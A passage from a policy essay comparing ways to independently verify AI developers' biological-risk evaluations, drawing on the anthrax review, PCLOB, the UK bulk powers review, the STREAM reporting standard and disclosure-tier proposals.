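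The committee was best at describing the limits of the evidence. Its main finding was that nobody could reach a definitive conclusion about the origin of the anthrax from "the available scientific evidence alone". It also printed the government's claims in a table beside its own comments. Three of the comparisons, shortened here, show how it worded agreement and doubt.

| The government's claim | The committee's comment |
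|---|---|
| Genetic tests had "conclusively identified" a flask in Ivins's laboratory as the parent of the mailed spores | The results were consistent with this but did not definitively demonstrate it |
| The sender must have had significant technical skill | There was no scientific basis for estimating the specific skills needed |
| Nobody had genetically engineered the spores | Later evidence strongly supported this |

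The same format would suit a system card. Without printing a scenario, a committee could print Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts and write beside it whether the transcripts demonstrated this, were merely consistent with it, or suggested the opposite.

Careful wording can leave findings open to more than one reading. When a reporter pressed the committee's chair, Alice Gast, to say plainly how far the committee agreed with the FBI, she said that the results were consistent with the link but that there were other possible explanations, and added, "We can't quantify that for you, unfortunately." Each side could then emphasize what suited it, and both readings were fair. The Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators had overstated the science, while the FBI, in a statement quoted in CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), said it had always relied on the whole investigation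 rather than the science alone.

### Speed, sponsors and a standing panel

The anthrax review took almost 22 months from its official start. The 2025 study took about nine months from the sponsors' first public briefing to publication, but the executive order that called for it came eight months before that briefing. If a committee had started a nine-month study of GPT-5.5 on the day OpenAI published its system card, it would report in January 2027. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At the Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 meeting, one participant pointed out that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

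An ordinary Academies study therefore can't inform the decision to release a particular model. It could still examine questions that change more slowly, such as whether a developer's tests measure what they should, or whether Anthropic was right to move its threshold for novel weapons from significant help to functional substitution. A finding that a type of test is unsound would remain useful through several generations of models.

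The flu board was much quicker because it already had members, staff and a framework for weighing risks when the papers arrived. Its first review took 40 days, which is longer than the week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5 but short enough to be useful if a developer shared its evidence early. The board's second review gives more reason to worry about sponsors. NIH could not dictate the votes, but it set the agenda, chose the speakers and told members which options were practical. The Defense Department's influence on the 2025 study was milder. The committee thanked it for "guidance in forming the scope", and that scope left out chatbots. A study of specialized tools was sensible, and there is no sign that anyone meant to shield the AI companies, but the sponsor had helped to decide what the committee would examine before its work began. If an AI company sponsored a study without an agency's involvement,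 the 1997 law wouldn't apply, and the public would have to rely on the Academies' own policies.

Several recent proposals call for continuous work on AI and biology, the main thing a standing panel would offer. The Academies' if-then strategy would have agencies reassess the risk whenever certain data or abilities appeared. The Federation of American Scientists listed among its policy options a rapid capability to measure uplift and track it over time. This would add new measurements, which is an evaluator's job, rather than check the ones that developers withhold. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes RAND's August 2026 plan, whose nine measures would limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".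 A standing scientific panel could test a statement like that against the companies' own evidence and identify the thresholds in question.

Such a panel would have to avoid the problems that the flu board and the anthrax committee ran into. It would need confidentiality agreements in place before a model arrived, since the anthrax committee had no time to change its terms when the classified files came to light. It should choose its own witnesses. Its members should be free to publish a dissent once it has passed the same check for hazardous details as the main report, so that they have less reason to put their objections in a letter that could leak.

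## The case for reviewers modelled on intelligence oversight

The anthrax committee left the classified files for somebody else to review. Democracies already give this kind of job to a few legislators, lawyers and officials, who can see what the intelligence agencies do in secret and are expected to report publicly on whether it is lawful and whether it works. Citizens can't read the intercepted messages, and most accept that they shouldn't. A similar body could read AI developers' red-teaming transcripts and tell the public what they show.

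Reviewers modelled on intelligence oversight would hold security clearances, so they could compare a company's threat scenarios with the government's classified intelligence on groups that want biological weapons. SecureBio can test the company's model but can't see that intelligence. CAISI and its partner agencies can probably see both, but they publish very little.

### Who appoints the overseers and who can silence them

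The table compares five existing overseers, including the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it may demand | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate intelligence committee | Party leaders, from among senators | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | The president can object, but the full Senate can overrule him |
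| CIA inspector general | The president, with Senate approval | The agency's records, though the CIA director can halt an inquiry and must tell Congress why | The agency, by keeping the findings classified |
| PCLOB | The president, with Senate approval; at most three of the five members from one party | Records from government agencies; for anyone else's, it must ask the attorney general for a subpoena | The agencies, by keeping material classified |
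| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from members the prime minister nominates | Information from the agencies, though ministers can refuse | The prime minister, for passages that would harm the agencies' work |
| UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | The home secretary | Secret documents, by custom rather than legal right | Ministers, who receive the report first |

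The Senate committee is formally the strongest, but in practice senators negotiate with the agencies over what to release. In the other cases, the government whose work is under review makes the final decision about what stays secret, though suppressing a report that everyone knows exists may embarrass it. The inspector general most closely resembles an embedded evaluator, with an office inside the organization and a duty to keep people outside it informed.

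### PCLOB and the telephone records

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. A week later, thirteen senators asked PCLOB for a public report. That summer the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases to which their surveillance had "contributed", 12 of which involved the phone records.

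A phone record can contribute to a case that investigators would have solved anyway. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) therefore examines whether investigators could have got the same results by other means. Much the same comparison defines uplift for an AI model. The board sorted the 12 cases into seven kinds of success, counting some cases more than once.

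| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
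| Helped directly to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The one unknown suspect it helped identify was a man in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway, because his phone number had already come up in other investigations. In the best-known case, a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the records supplied a phone number for a conspirator the FBI already knew about.

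This statement about secret evidence was specific but revealed little of the evidence itself. Readers learned how many cases there were, what test the board applied and how each kind of case came out. The board described four cases in detail, and officials had already discussed all four in public.

The criticism is hard to dismiss because the agencies compiled the list themselves and presumably included everything that would have helped them. A favourable finding based on the same list would have been much weaker. The same applies to transcripts that an AI company picks for a reviewer. If they show a model giving an expert serious help, the company can hardly complain about the selection, but if they show only the model's mistakes, the reviewer needs to see the rest.

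PCLOB also had better publication terms than those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts. It let the agencies check draft passages for factual accuracy but didn't show them its conclusions for approval, though it did brief the White House on its conclusions before publication. The classification review changed neither the analysis nor the recommendations. Two of the five members disagreed with the finding that the programme was illegal, and the board printed their separate statements with the report.

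The board could only advise. A year later its first recommendation, to end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, was still "not implemented", as the digital rights group EFF pointed out. Congress ended the programme later in 2015.

### Anderson's review of bulk powers

In 2016 the British Parliament was debating a bill on four "bulk powers", which let the intelligence agencies collect data about large numbers of people, most of whom were not suspected of anything. The opposition wanted an independent review of whether the agencies needed these powers. The government asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to carry it out. He delivered his report two months after the government announced the review.

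In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) describes putting the agencies to "strict proof" of their claims. He worked with a former technology director of GCHQ (the agency that intercepts communications), a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, and a barrister who had represented suspects in cases involving secret evidence. They examined about 60 case studies and questioned some 85 intelligence officials, partly about whether other methods would have worked. For many of the cases, they also read the intelligence reports written at the time, so they didn't have to rely on summaries prepared for the review.

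Anderson also asked for internal documents about how useful the powers were, and specifically for any that hurt the agencies' case. The agencies called the request unprecedented but handed over a large quantity of unredacted documents. One recorded "shortcomings" in GCHQ's hacking techniques in one area of its work. Anderson reported this, along with GCHQ's explanation that it had moved resources elsewhere, but didn't name the area. Someone reviewing an AI developer could do the same with the developer's internal emails about a weak test.

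He judged each power separately:

- Bulk interception, the collection of messages and data about them as they travel between countries, was of "vital utility". Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on it.
- The bulk acquisition of communications data from phone and internet companies had helped disrupt terrorist operations and almost certainly saved lives. It contributed to about 5% of GCHQ's reports.
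- Bulk personal datasets, large databases mostly about people of no interest to the agencies, were of "great utility" for identifying suspects and possible agents.
- For bulk equipment interference, the hacking of many devices at once, there was a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case.

The agencies had never used the last of these powers. As evidence, they could offer only two similar operations under narrower rules and some hypothetical examples, one of them about biological weapons. A single verdict on all four powers would have hidden how weak this evidence was. A reviewer of evidence about AI could likewise give separate findings on novices and experts, and on known and novel biological agents.

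The prime minister had the final decision on whether to publish, and the government released the report unaltered. Anderson's note of the same day, *Bulk Powers Review* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2016), adds that the report had no redactions or confidential annex. But secrecy had already limited what he wrote. He would have liked to give more detail about which companies' data the agencies were collecting, and officials told him that breaking down some of GCHQ's figures further would damage national security.

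The campaign group Liberty objected to how Anderson had chosen his team. Security clearance can take six months and the review had much less time, so he could appoint only people who were already cleared. Liberty pointed out in *Liberty's Response to the Report of the Bulk Powers Review* that this favoured people with current or recent ties to the state. Anderson defended his choice by saying that nobody could have challenged GCHQ on technical matters without having known its secret systems. Both points are fair, and both would apply to AI reviewers who used to work for a developer.

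Liberty also complained that Anderson had not tested whether the powers were necessary, which is only partly right. He did consider alternatives, and concluded that in the great majority of the cases nothing else could have replaced the bulk powers. But he deliberately avoided calling them "necessary", because his terms of reference, which the home secretary had set after consulting the opposition, left questions of proportionality and safeguards to Parliament. The UK government then announced that the report made "absolutely clear the critical importance of bulk powers". That reasonably summarises his findings on how useful the powers were, but a casual reader could take it as an endorsement of the bill, which he had not been asked to judge.

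### Redaction, delay and dismissal

These two reports are among the best of their kind. Elsewhere, governments have cut or delayed overseers' reports and dismissed the overseers.

The Senate intelligence committee spent years investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its staff had to read the documents on computers in a building that the CIA provided. In 2010 the agency removed hundreds of documents that it had already made available, and CIA employees later searched files on the committee's side of the network. The CIA's own inspector general confirmed in 2014 that the search had been improper, which shows that an inspector general can find fault with the agency it belongs to. Embedded evaluators could face similar interference because they also work on systems that the company under review controls.

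The committee voted in April 2014 to publish a summary, and the White House let the CIA lead in deciding what to remove. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, complained in August that the agency's cuts hid facts that supported the findings. One dispute was over the pseudonyms the committee had given CIA officers. The agency wanted them removed too, which would have prevented readers from telling whether the same officer had been involved in several incidents. The committee published the summary of about 500 pages in December, with roughly 7% of the text blacked out. The full report, of more than 6,700 pages, remained classified.

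Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, delayed a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee without disputing its contents. The committee sent him the report, on Russian interference in British politics, on 17 October 2019. His office had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for the December election, so people voted without seeing it. Johnson cleared it soon after the election, but the old committee no longer existed and a new one did not form until July 2020. The new committee published the report within days, nine months after Johnson had received it. An attestation about a particular AI model would be almost worthless after such a delay, just as a nine-month Academies study would come too late.

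PCLOB had already spent more than four years, from January 2008 to August 2012, without any members. In January 2025 President Trump's staff emailed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, he dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Felten, a computer scientist, had given a board made up mostly of lawyers some technical expertise. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained. PCLOB could no longer open or close projects, The Record reported, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

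LeBlanc told Just Security that the loss also concerned Europeans, because an agreement on sending personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports. Other countries might come to rely on an American attestation about AI in the same way, and would then be just as exposed to a change of president.

The courts have not settled whether the dismissals were legal. In May 2025 a judge ruled that they were not, ordered the members' reinstatement and barred the president from removing them without cause (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). In July the appeals court suspended that order while it considered the government's appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in a similar dispute (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight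 Board*, 2025).

In that decision, *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the court held by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, and Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must control the commission because it exercises executive power. PCLOB's defenders can reply that the board only reviews and advises. But the government has also argued, without relying on the Constitution, that the law creating the board never clearly protected members from dismissal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025).

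PCLOB's case was still before the appeals court on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the members. Four days later, a panel of that court considered dismissals from two little-known government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). PCLOB was probably one of them. Whatever the court decides, it would be unwise to design an AI overseer on the assumption that a president can't dismiss its members. Congress could instead place the overseer in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

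### What would carry over to AI and biology

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an overseer of this kind for AI and biological weapons. The nearest proposals cover parts of it. Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, two civil liberties lawyers, argued in 2024 that oversight of AI in national security should be modelled on PCLOB, but they were writing about the government's own use of AI. The Department of Homeland Security has suggested training evaluators with security clearances, which would supply suitable people but not a body for them to report through.

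The methods would transfer easily. A reviewer could require strict proof of a developer's claims, read what its testers wrote at the time and ask for the documents that weaken its case. Reviewers could also adapt PCLOB's table by going through a set of red-teaming transcripts and counting how often the model had saved an expert time, confirmed something the expert already knew, or solved a problem the expert had failed to solve. Readers would learn more from those counts than from a median score of 2 out of 4, and the counts would be about as safe to publish.

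PCLOB's access would be much harder to reproduce. The board and the NSA both belong to the executive branch, and the president had personally asked the board to look into the matter, so the agencies had strong reason to cooperate. AI companies hold their own evidence and can usually refuse to share it. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. An American or British overseer would need a new law to compel access. Without one, it would depend on companies' goodwill, as hired evaluators do, and its security clearances would help little because most of the companies' files don't require them.

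Giving an overseer security clearance could make its findings harder to publish. A developer's transcripts are confidential but mostly not classified, so the government has no general power to stop the company from describing them. If the overseer combined them with secret intelligence, its report would need classification review, and officials could remove findings about the company's product. The overseer could reduce this risk by writing up its findings on the company's evidence separately, before adding any intelligence.

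Reviewing an AI model also requires a different kind of judgement. PCLOB was mostly judging past events, since the 12 investigations had already happened and the files recorded who had found what, and when. A reviewer of an AI model has to forecast what an attacker could do with it, usually without any real attack to study. The closest parallel is Anderson's verdict on bulk equipment interference, where he had no record of use to examine and found only a "not yet proven" case.

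Lawyers skilled at cross-examining officials can't settle such a forecast alone. Anderson foresaw a similar problem with surveillance technology. His only recommendation was for a panel of security-cleared academics and industry experts, independent of the agencies, to advise the new surveillance regulator, and Parliament created one. An AI overseer could have a similar panel of virologists and AI testers. Its members would also need clearances, which Anderson said took about four months even when expedited, so the overseer would have to recruit them well before a developer had a model ready to test.

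Overseers also have to keep some secrets they would rather disclose. When Anderson was preparing his 2015 report on surveillance law, officials briefed him fully on the bulk collection of communications data, but he couldn't mention it because the government did not admit to the practice until that November. Members of an AI oversight body might be in the same position if they learned that a model had a dangerous ability and merely announcing it would tell attackers where to look.

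## The case for publishing the evidence instead

Hired evaluators, academies and cleared overseers ask the public to accept a conclusion about evidence it can't see. If the reviewer makes a mistake, hardly anyone else can find it. Scientists usually catch each other's mistakes by publishing their methods and data, so that rivals can criticize the work and try to repeat it. Some researchers, open-model advocates and evaluators want the same for AI and biology. Developers would publish nearly everything about their tests and withhold only the parts that are dangerous in themselves.

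### The argument from replication

A result that outsiders can't repeat is weak evidence, even if it is right. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes some findings about closed AI systems as "essentially anecdotes" because other research groups have no access to the systems. It adds that prominent researchers had already called on the field to disregard analyses based on anecdotes.

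OpenAI's report on o3, a model it released in April 2025, shows what outsiders can add. In the report, o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as o1, which looked like no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later published its recommended method, which requires the model to find every correct statement. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* A reviewer who only checked OpenAI's report against the company's records would have confirmed the 59% figure, which was accurate.

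Criticism can also correct a claim that a danger exists. This matters especially to advocates of open models, which anyone can download, because an alarming study might lead governments to restrict such models. *Propaganda or Science*, a critique of the evidence against open models, says the evidence must show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. One study it criticized had no comparison group using Google. An author of that study, posting as a g, conceded that the claim about the open models of the time "does not follow from the paper", but stood by the warning about future ones. The critic was able to find the fault from a published description of the experiment, without a clearance or contract.

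*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the same complaint about the whole field. Most of its authors were academics or worked at research institutes, but some worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which release downloadable models and so had a stake in the answer. The paper quoted the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and compared four early uplift studies. In one, Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or their expertise. The paper urged policymakers to stop relying on assessments that lack rigour, and a company that withholds its methods can't show that its assessment is rigorous. The complaint about missing methods has held up better than the paper's conclusion that the available models posed no immediate risk, which applied to the models of 2024 and is out of date.

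Two trials published in February 2026 show why the methods matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. In the other trial, the nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between those with AI and those without.

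If the public had received only two attestations, one reporting large uplift and the other none, they would have seemed to contradict each other. Both teams published their designs, so readers can see that one study measured answers on a screen and the other measured laboratory work, and that both may be right. Zhang and colleagues also reported weaknesses in their trial. For example, participants knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how well they did.

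Evaluators also argue from the history of other industries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Those companies set out to deceive, and nobody has shown that AI developers have done so in their biological tests, but secrecy hides honest mistakes just as well as deception.

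### What STREAM asks for

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the most detailed attempt to specify what developers should publish about chemical and biological tests. It has 28 items in six groups. Its designers, who include people from SecureBio, METR, Stanford and the AI governance research organization GovAI, consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies.

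| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 items) | The ability tested and the kind of attacker it matters for; which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Building and grading the test (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. If people graded the answers: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model graded them: which model, its instructions, and whether anyone checked its grades |
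| Drawing out the model's ability (3) | The version tested; the safeguards in place and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Results (3) | Typical or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; scores under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. If not: the reason, and another yardstick |
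| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating what results would have changed its conclusion. For the full point, it must also say whether it registered those conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible outsider. Registering them makes it harder to change a threshold after seeing the scores.

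Under STREAM, developers can withhold hazardous details without losing marks if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's attestation in the report. They can also redact the sample question. The designers' invented example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but still shows how many steps the answer contained, roughly how long it was, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. SecureBio similarly replaced the dangerous parts of a GPT-5.5 refusal with labels.

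So even the leading standard for publication relies on attestations, though much narrower ones. A reviewer might confirm that the testers' secret prompting methods were thorough, and readers could judge the rest of the test themselves.

The standard covers question sets and automated tasks. It offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials and nothing comparable on red-teaming, so it leaves out the evidence on which Anthropic based much of its verdict on Mythos 5.1. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a useless test, though outsiders could then see that the test was useless.

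### How system cards scored

In October 2025, three of STREAM's designers scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items counted, including eight in full. No single test met that many. The best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

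All three reports missed the other seven items. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's ability, or concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one as 33 questions about biological weapons and specific steps in making them, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

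The graders created the standard they used for these scores, and they acknowledged that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their judgements, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, and those reports were among the most detailed then available. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no published chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1.

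Nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for a newer system card, but there are other signs of change. OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across different amounts of reasoning rather than as a single score, so readers can see how much a user might gain by letting the model reason longer. SecureBio has put all its model scores on a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years.

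*Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a reporting scheme for AI tests in general, in which evaluators fill in a template that people and machines can read. Evaluators must also explain any field they leave blank, so a program could find the gaps in many reports at once.

Even so, reports remain hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) found that companies still used different methods, baselines and formats for biological evaluations. It recommended a standard format for reporting uplift.

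### Canada's argument for maximum transparency

The Canadian AI Safety Institute reached a similar position in 2026. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency" and that every evaluator should at least publish the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no separate item for conflicts of interest.

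A score reported without its uncertainty can mislead. In the paper's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The paper then lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that could leak into training data. For a dangerous dataset, it suggests that evaluators publish how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless made-up examples. Evaluators could share more with governments and other trusted bodies, and give developers the details of any weakness.

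The list does not include a model's overall result. The Canadian institute belongs to a network of ten government bodies, including its British and American counterparts. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the paper as "a case for maximum transparency". By the paper's standards, UK AISI could have withheld its biology questions in 2024 but would have had trouble justifying its decision to withhold all its findings without a reason. But the paper is only a proposal and does not bind the network's members.

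### The reply

If a tester finds a reliable way past a model's safeguards, the full details that would convince a sceptic would also show an attacker how to do it. The Canadian paper acknowledges this risk and warns against publishing an "adversarial playbook".

The same problem arises with specific threats. In April 2026, the geneticist Kevin Esvelt told the New York Times that some chatbots had given detailed answers combining science with strategic planning, such as identifying vulnerable targets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Readers would need the transcripts to decide who was right, but if Esvelt was right, nobody should print them. A trusted reviewer is the obvious person to settle it.

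Test questions also become less reliable once they are published. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one test early and asked participants not to look up the answers to the other. Published questions can also leak into training data. The Canadian paper concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce that risk only by withholding a large share of the questions, which limits how far anyone can repeat the tests.

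McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing even a very detailed report may not let others repeat the results, since the developer may have used a private version of the model. Much of the best evidence about uplift comes from helpful-only models, which developers don't release. Outsiders could criticize the published methods, but they would need special access to rerun the tests.

Giving little weight to uncheckable claims also carries a risk. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, argues that missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, so waiting for certainty can do harm that critics rarely count. This is a good reason to take an uncheckable warning seriously for a while, but it doesn't support an uncheckable reassurance, such as a developer's statement that its model falls below a threshold. The advocates of publication have the better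 case on such reassurances.

### Methods and limits by default

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts much of this. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing a study's analysis methods, main findings and limitations, and withholding specific weaknesses and private datasets. STREAM and the Canadian paper recommend nearly the same division.

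The Forum would share in-depth methods and detailed interpretation only within trusted networks, whereas STREAM recommends including both in the public report unless a particular passage is hazardous. The Forum also says that the right level of disclosure may depend on the result, so readers could not see the analysis just when a test has found something worrying. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that isn't core to the results, which seems a workable compromise.

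Developers leave out some evidence that clearly falls within the part agreed to be public. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biological and chemical scores only with those of other Gemini models. The STREAM scorers added human experts' results from published papers and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. One comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. All the expert scores were already published, so Google could have included them without telling an attacker anything new.

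## How much a public statement can say without adding to the danger

Even if everyone agrees to publish methods and limits and to withhold dangerous details, a reviewer writing an attestation must still decide how much detail each sentence can include. The attestation needs enough detail to be useful to readers, but too much might help an attacker.

The most detailed guide to sorting this material is a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in March 2025. The Forum has written about biology several times since, but its *Publications* page lists no replacement.

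### The three tiers

The Forum sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into tiers by who may see them. An asterisk marks an item whose tier may change depending on the test results.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; general methods; full methods and results for public tests; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
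| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Full threat scenarios\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
| Private | The developer and, where they need it, the evaluator, the company deploying the model or national security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

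The Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so creates no hazard. For the most severe threats, it would keep the full scenario mostly private even within trusted networks.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about how much to publish on enhancing a model, for example by giving it tools or extra training. Many wanted the details public because a test score means little without them. Others worried that they would show an attacker how to get more out of the model. The Forum suggested that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent on enhancement, or a general principle such as the use of tools. The hours are especially useful because they indicate how hard the testers tried without giving an attacker anything to copy.

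### When the result changes the tier

The public would normally learn which model the evaluators had tested. But if the evaluators found a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of an attack, the Forum would withhold the model's name. Evaluators could still tell trusted networks that an unnamed model had a weakness. The main findings can also be withheld from the public, leaving only an overall level of risk in the public statement.

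The brief isn't entirely consistent about whether to name models that are already on the market. In one place the Forum recommends naming such a model even if the results are worrying, so that outside security experts can help. In another it recommends against naming any model with a serious exploitable weakness. A reviewer would have to choose, and the better choice probably depends on whether the developer can fix the weakness quickly.

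Some of the experts wanted more openness whenever a developer makes an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. One example is Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace scarce weapons experts. These experts argued that if a model really lacks the ability, describing its performance is less likely to help anyone do harm, and that outsiders need the details to check a claim on which the case for safety depends.

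This argument is good, but a model's failure doesn't make the test harmless, because the questions and answer key may still describe a real route to a weapon. The extra openness should therefore cover the model's scores, a general description of its mistakes and how much effort the testers made, but not the test material.

### What a specific reassurance is worth

How much a reviewer's reassuring statement should lower concern depends on how often the reviewer would issue the same statement about a dangerous model. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

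Suppose readers start with a 10% chance that a model gives material uplift, meaning enough to make a practical difference. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would give material uplift and 900 would not. A reviewer might issue a vague reassurance, such as "we found no significant concerns", for 95% of the harmless models and 60% of the dangerous ones. That is 855 harmless models and 60 dangerous ones, so the chance that a model with this reassurance is dangerous is

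60 / (60 + 855) ≈ 6.6%.

Now suppose the reviewer issues a specific reassurance for 90% of the harmless models and only 10% of the dangerous ones. That is 810 harmless models and 10 dangerous ones, and the chance becomes

10 / (10 + 810) ≈ 1.2%.

The vague statement leaves the reader's estimate of the risk close to 10%, while the specific one cuts it to about an eighth of that. An honest reviewer can sign the vague statement for many dangerous models because it would still be true, in a sense, if the testers had worked for one afternoon, considered only novices or decided that a worrying result was not "significant". A statement that gives the hours of testing, the kind of attacker and the size of the effect rules out most of these possibilities. However, more harmless models fail to get the specific reassurance (90) than the vague one (45).

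Specific wording can't make up for weak tests. If the tests missed material uplift so often that the reviewer would issue the specific statement for half of the dangerous models, a model that received the statement would still have a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, hardly lower than after the vague statement.

### What silence gives away

In the same invented example, the reviewer would not issue the specific reassurance for 90 harmless models and 90 dangerous ones. Anyone who knew the reviewer's habits would therefore put the chance of material uplift from any one of these models at 50%. An attacker could use the same calculation to choose which models to try.

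Vague wording doesn't solve this. If the reviewer didn't issue even the vague reassurance, the chance that the model is dangerous would be 47%. Vague wording hides 60 dangerous models from attackers instead of 10, but only by falsely reassuring everyone else about them.

Any rule that bases what to publish on the result reveals something about the result. If developers publish a full analysis after good results and only a risk level after bad ones, readers will treat a short report as a warning. Readers could take CAISI's absence from the GPT-6 Astra card that way, since its earlier finding on GPT-5.5 was mildly reassuring. UK AISI revealed much less in 2024 by using the same wording to withhold its findings on two models.

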